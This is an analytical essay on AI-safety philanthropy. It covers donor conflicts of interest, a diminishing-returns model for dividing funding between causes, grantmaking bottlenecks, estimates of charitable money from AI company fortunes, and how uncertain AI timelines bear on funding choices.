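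The new donors will probably narrow the range of causes, because people who have built careers in AI are likely to think it matters more than volcanoes or nuclear weapons. *Doing EA Better* made a similar point about existing donors, noting that AI is the threat that most interests people who got rich in computing.

Within AI, the approach most at risk of neglect is slowing or stopping development. Cremer and Kemp observed that researchers who readily consider stopping dangerous work in biology seldom consider it for AI. They suspected this was because AI is central to the future those researchers want. A donor whose fortune consists of shares in an AI company has a more direct reason to avoid the subject. A good test of whether the new money has widened the debate will therefore be how much of it reaches groups that want to slow AI down.

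The same shares create a conflict of interest. Strict regulation or a damaging investigation could cost the donor money, so grantmakers may go easy on the donor's employer. Grantees can guess what would be unwelcome without being told. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. If much of Coefficient's money came from Anthropic employees, Redwood would be in an awkward position investigating Anthropic. Berger said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and a watchdog funded by their employees' shares would be uncomfortably close to self-regulation.

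The conflict could also make funders too harsh. Donors from one company might favour investigations and rules that hurt its rivals, and Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger denied it and said that Coefficient does not have the same personal stakes as the companies. OpenAI could still dismiss a critical report from a Coefficient grantee as a competitor's work, however accurate it was. People in the industry who think safety fears are overstated can also argue that organisations whose budgets depend on AI being dangerous have a reason to keep finding dangers. That is true of any charity that fights a danger, so it justifies checking the findings but not ignoring them.

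Conflicts of this kind are not new. Moskovitz still held a lot of stock in Meta, which builds its own AI models, when he was already the largest donor to AI safety. Owning shares also doesn't always make a donor lenient. An employee who funds work that might restrain her own company gives up the donation and risks lowering the value of her shares, which is some evidence that she is sincere.

Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares before they give, or by committing the money to a fund whose staff they cannot overrule. Neither step would remove their loyalty to former colleagues. Grantmakers have ties of their own. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers arranged to send part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which one of them had started, Lightcone waived its 5% in fees. A reader replied that the bigger conflict was that many recipients would be friends and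 former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this inevitable in so small a field, and acceptable as long as people acknowledged it.

Acknowledging conflicts of interest would mean publishing funders' personal ties to grantees. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that several grants had gone to its managers' housemates and friends. According to *Doing EA Better*, the fund then appears to have stopped publishing such disclosures, two years after Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's relationships with grantees.

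## Where the views part, and the evidence on each point

A larger and more independent group of funders would still disagree about how much money AI should get. Some of that disagreement is about values, such as how much future generations count. Much of the rest is about three questions of fact: how quickly extra AI funding becomes less useful, whether people trained for one risk can help with another, and when transformative AI will arrive.

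### How quickly returns fall

Suppose a funder can spend on AI, biosecurity or general capacity, and weights their importance (w) at 10 for AI and 1 for each of the others. If an area already has x dollars, the next dollar there does w / x^e units of good, where a higher e means returns fall more steeply.

The funder should shift money until the next dollar does equal good in all three areas. That dollar does w / x^e of good, so each area's share should be proportional to w^(1/e). If e is 2 and AI's w is 10 times biosecurity's, AI gets about $3.20 (the square root of 10) for every dollar that biosecurity gets.

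| Steepness (e) | Effect of doubling an area's money on the value of its next dollar | AI | Biosecurity | General capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by about 30% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | halves | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | falls by three quarters | 61% | 19% | 19% |

The weights are the same in every row, but the share left for everything except AI rises from 2% for a funder who thinks returns fall slowly to 39% for one who thinks they fall fast.

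Funders who disagree about how important AI is can also divide their money the same way. One who thinks AI is 100 times as important, with e at 2, gives it 83%, as does one who thinks it is ten times as important, with e at 1. So you can't tell from a funder's budget alone how important it thinks AI is.

Open Philanthropy's staff assumed logarithmic returns by default for fields without good data, which is the same as setting e at 1 in this model. Karnofsky, also on its staff, guessed in 2016 that beyond a certain point ten times the money would do only about twice the good, which implies an e of about 0.7. He used the guess to argue for spreading money across worldviews, but with these weights an e of 0.7 would give AI 93% of the money.

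The right value of e probably depends on how long the funder is willing to wait. Over one year, extra money mostly reaches the same organisations with the same staff, and returns fall steeply. Over five years, those organisations can hire and new ones can start. If AI safety doubled its capacity to use money and the other areas didn't, AI's best share with e at 1 would rise from 83% to 91%.

### What limits AI safety work now

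Technical safety research comes closest to a test. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending there in 2025 after deciding that money and talent had become the main limits. If nothing else had changed, the model implies that the last dollar spent in 2025 did 54% as much good as the last dollar spent in 2024 if e is 0.5, 29% if e is 1, and 9% if e is 2.

Better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, so the 2025 grants may have been nearly as good as the earlier ones. Staff found more than 200 grants they thought worth making, but without ratings of the weakest ones, outsiders can't tell how far returns fell.

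Spending seems to have kept rising. The volunteer who estimates funders' AI safety budgets put Coefficient's 2025 figure at $400 million, counting only public grants. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's AI staff expected Good Ventures to make around $1 billion in AI grants this year. Those grants and the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations would together use up the whole $2 billion that Smith expected Coefficient to give away in 2026, so the year's total will probably be higher.

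The recruiter said the main shortage was people to find and check grants. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Staff had already closed an open call for proposals to spend more time looking for founders and helping them start new organisations.

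One commenter, who has sometimes picked grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this puzzling. The commenter could immediately name five organisations, including MATS and the AI testing group METR, that could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary recommenders study such groups for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this process works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

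The recruiter answered that a good organisation may still be short of money for several reasons:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- Its additional projects would do some good, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting in a queue.

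Only the projects below the bar are evidence of diminishing returns, because a queue means good grants exist and nobody has had time to make them. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would help the fund choose, and counting the reasons would show how much unmet demand comes from falling returns and how much from delay.

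Staff at the Transformative AI Fund think the field's main shortage is of organisations. Training programmes have multiplied, but there is much less help for people who want to start an organisation. Good founders are hard to find, but the fund's staff argue that more people would try if they didn't have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If that is right, the field may soon have more trained researchers than jobs for them, and another employer would do more good than another training programme.

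The former Long-Term Future Fund manager doubts that evaluators' hours are the main limit partly because, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work they fund and their past commitments make it hard to change direction. If so, hiring more of them would bring diminishing returns, because they would find more of the same kind of grant.

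These claims partly serve the interests of the groups making them. The team that wants to hire grantmakers says grantmakers are scarce, and the fund that pays for new organisations says organisations are. They may all be right about different stages of a project, which needs a founder, somebody to notice it, and money. Coefficient also has to compete for staff with AI companies that pay some people millions of dollars a year. Berger is considering changes to make its pay more competitive and expects to support other safety organisations in doing the same. Part of any budget increase would then go to paying the same people more.

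Returns probably differ within AI as well. One Anthropic employee has argued that safety research now has plenty of money, while groups that lobby for AI laws are still short of it. If so, a single e for AI is too crude, because the value of the next dollar may have fallen a long way in research but hardly at all in advocacy.

Coefficient could settle much of this from its own files. Staff could ask outsiders to rate a sample of its 2024 and 2025 technical safety grants without knowing the year of each, and compare the grants that were narrowly approved in each year. They would have to wait until the projects had produced something, but the exercise would cost little compared with the spending it could guide.

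### How much new money is coming

In May Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated how much AI fortunes will add to charity. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls the result napkin math. She added up three sums:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion at the time, so its stake came to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. She took their combined holding as 13% of a $900 billion company, which makes the pledge about $90 billion.
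- She put employees' charitable accounts at about $60 billion. Another estimate had given $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. She assumed donors would like to spend a tenth of it each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, the figure would be about $111 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion. Americans now give about $600 billion a year to charity.

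Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at that price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge rose by only about a quarter while the company's value rose by two thirds, because the founders own less of the company than assumed, about 9%. But Ransohoff's total leaves out the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which will receive 5% of the shares, worth $75 billion. Anthropic says that roughly a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit in one way or another, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. That would be $300 billion, twice what Ransohoff allowed for the company's founders and employees.

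Her estimate of the assets therefore looks reasonable, and possibly low, as long as the shares keep their value. Her assumption about spending is much less secure. In a public discussion with Berger in July, reported in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people tend to give away about 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap between their rates, because his appears to describe giving from private wealth, while hers applies to money that donors have already promised to charity.

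Reich also worried about where the money would be held. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Sponsors of these funds report average payouts of 15% to 20% a year, which would support Ransohoff's figure. But they don't publish the rate for each account, so a few accounts with high payouts could hide many that pay out little or nothing. Private foundations must pay out 5% a year, and at that rate $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year. Anthropic is setting up its own fund as a wholly owned company, which has no minimum payout.

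The OpenAI Foundation, the largest holder, plans to give away $1 billion this year, less than half of one percent of its stake. At Ransohoff's rate of a tenth, it would give $22 billion. New foundations usually start slowly, so this year's figure is weak evidence about 2030, but strong evidence against $37 billion arriving soon. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

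Berger thought the order of magnitude was right but the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure would imply. He expected unusually large and fast increases for AI safety, though he did not estimate its share. Even 5% of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, slightly more than the volunteer expects from Coefficient and the five other large funders together in 2026.

That would change what existing funders ought to do even if their views stayed the same. The funder with e at 1 thinks $1.2 billion should go $1 billion to AI and $100 million each to biosecurity and general capacity. If it has $500 million and other donors have already put $700 million into AI, it should give $300 million to AI and $200 million to the other two, so only 60% of its own money goes to AI. If others have already put $1 billion into AI and it has $200 million, it should give AI nothing.

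This reasoning holds only if the new donors fund roughly what the old ones would have. They might avoid groups that want to slow AI down, as critics of AI money fear, and those groups would then remain a good use of the older funders' money. The reasoning also fails if the new money takes years to arrive, because a funder that has already moved to other causes would leave a gap.

### Whether capacity built for one risk serves another

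The argument for general capacity depends on targeted money being mostly wasted if the funder picks the wrong risk. In the earlier example with five possible risks, where a well-aimed grant did 10 units of good and a general one did 3, a targeted grant was better only if the funder was more than 30% sure it had picked the right risk.

Now suppose a fifth of the value carries over, so that people trained for AI safety do 2 units of good if the danger turns out to be a pandemic. If p is the chance that AI is the decisive risk, the AI grant does 2 + 8p units of good on average, which beats the general grant when p is above 12.5%. If five risks are equally likely, each has a 20% chance, so even a funder with no idea which one will matter should prefer a targeted grant. The case for general capacity can therefore depend on whether the carry-over is closer to zero or a fifth, and nobody has measured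 the carry-over.

MATS alumni have the best-documented careers, but MATS does not appear to publish how many of the small minority outside full-time AI safety work went into biosecurity. A funder wants to know whether alumni could help if a pandemic started. A low number would be weak evidence that they couldn't, because it would reflect where people choose to work while AI safety has the money and the attention.

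MATS itself is an example of movement in the other direction. The students who began it were affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which covered existential risk in general. 80,000 Hours and many earlier grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund also turned to AI. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is" and that other causes can suffer.

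Her remark could support either side. If organisations move into AI for the money, they might also leave for it, so a funder could build capacity under any label and redirect it later. But a group that changes its subject for a grant hasn't shown that it is good at the new one. Some policy groups already work on both AI and biosecurity, and they are probably the easiest to redirect, because knowing how a ministry works is useful for either subject.

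Grantmaking skill seems to transfer fairly well. Coefficient's AI recruiter wrote that several people hired straight from university or around graduate school had directed large sums within 18 months, though a reader pointed out that all of them had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, previously led a group of donors supporting effective altruism's infrastructure, and the director of EA Funds, Loïc Watine, came from global poverty research.

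Subject knowledge transfers less easily between fields. Coefficient wants several years' experience for specialist posts, such as those in information security or on China. The Transformative AI Fund excludes most biosecurity and nuclear projects partly because its staff lack the expertise to judge them. Someone who can run a training programme for AI researchers could probably run one for virologists, but would need help choosing the participants.

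Two cheap steps would improve the evidence. Training programmes could ask alumni every few years which risk they work on, including those who have left the field. Funders could also ask biosecurity employers to compare applicants with AI safety training to applicants from other fields. If the AI-trained applicants did no better than equally able people without that training, its carry-over to biosecurity would be close to zero.

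### How much time is left

Forecasts of transformative AI now range from next year to after mid-century, often for the same forecaster. Coefficient's recruiter reported in May that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. Toby Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin this summer that his median date for it was 2038, and that he could not rule it out within nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, gives an 80% range for some advanced capabilities that runs from 2027 to after 2050.

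Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that planners should consider the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive instead of picking one. Early arrival calls for defences now, while late arrival calls for preparing for a world that will have changed a good deal by then. He also says that professionals working on the transition are already hedging strongly against early arrival. If so, work that pays off only after 2035 may be the neglected part, even if early arrival is quite likely.

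Forethought, an institute that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, discusses when funders should spend in a rough note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note says a funder should consider both how likely each arrival date is and how much good the money would do if that date proved right, which it calls leverage. It estimates only how leverage differs between dates, not how likely the dates are. Early arrival may be likely and still deserve less money if funders can buy little that is useful in the time.

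Suppose a research grant does 6 units of good if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 4 if it arrives later, because some of the findings will be out of date. A programme that introduces students to catastrophic risk does no good if AI arrives by 2030 and 8 units if it arrives later. The two do equal expected good if the chance of arrival by 2030 is 40%, and the student programme does more if the chance is lower. A funder can therefore regard early AI as a serious possibility and still fund work that takes longer to have an effect.

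Like outreach to students, some work on AI is slow. Berger hopes that helping to start organisations now will allow much larger grants in 2027 and 2028, which is about when some company employees expect AI research to be automated. On their view, Coefficient's longer-term plans for AI would also come late. Existing general capacity keeps its value if timelines are short, because a working team of forecasters can start on a new question right away. New capacity, whether general or specific to AI, loses the most value.

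Short timelines don't always increase the share of the budget that should go to AI. A funder who comes to expect transformative AI within a few years will give AI more weight, but organisations will have less time to grow, so returns may fall more steeply. If AI's weight rises from 10 to 30 and e, which measures how steeply returns fall, rises from 1 to 2 in every area, AI's share falls from 83% to 73%. Donors might also spend faster in every area. Reich argued in Asterisk that anyone who believes AI will bring material abundance in ten or twenty years should give their money away before then, while more causes still need it.

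Waiting would settle the question of timing, but too late to be useful. Until then, a funder can check which forecasters have done best on shorter-term questions. Berger reports that AI specialists have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters have over the last couple of years. A funder can also watch direct measures of progress, such as METR's estimate of how long a software task an AI system can complete half the time. That estimate has been rising faster, but METR is struggling to maintain it because AI systems can now do nearly all the test tasks.
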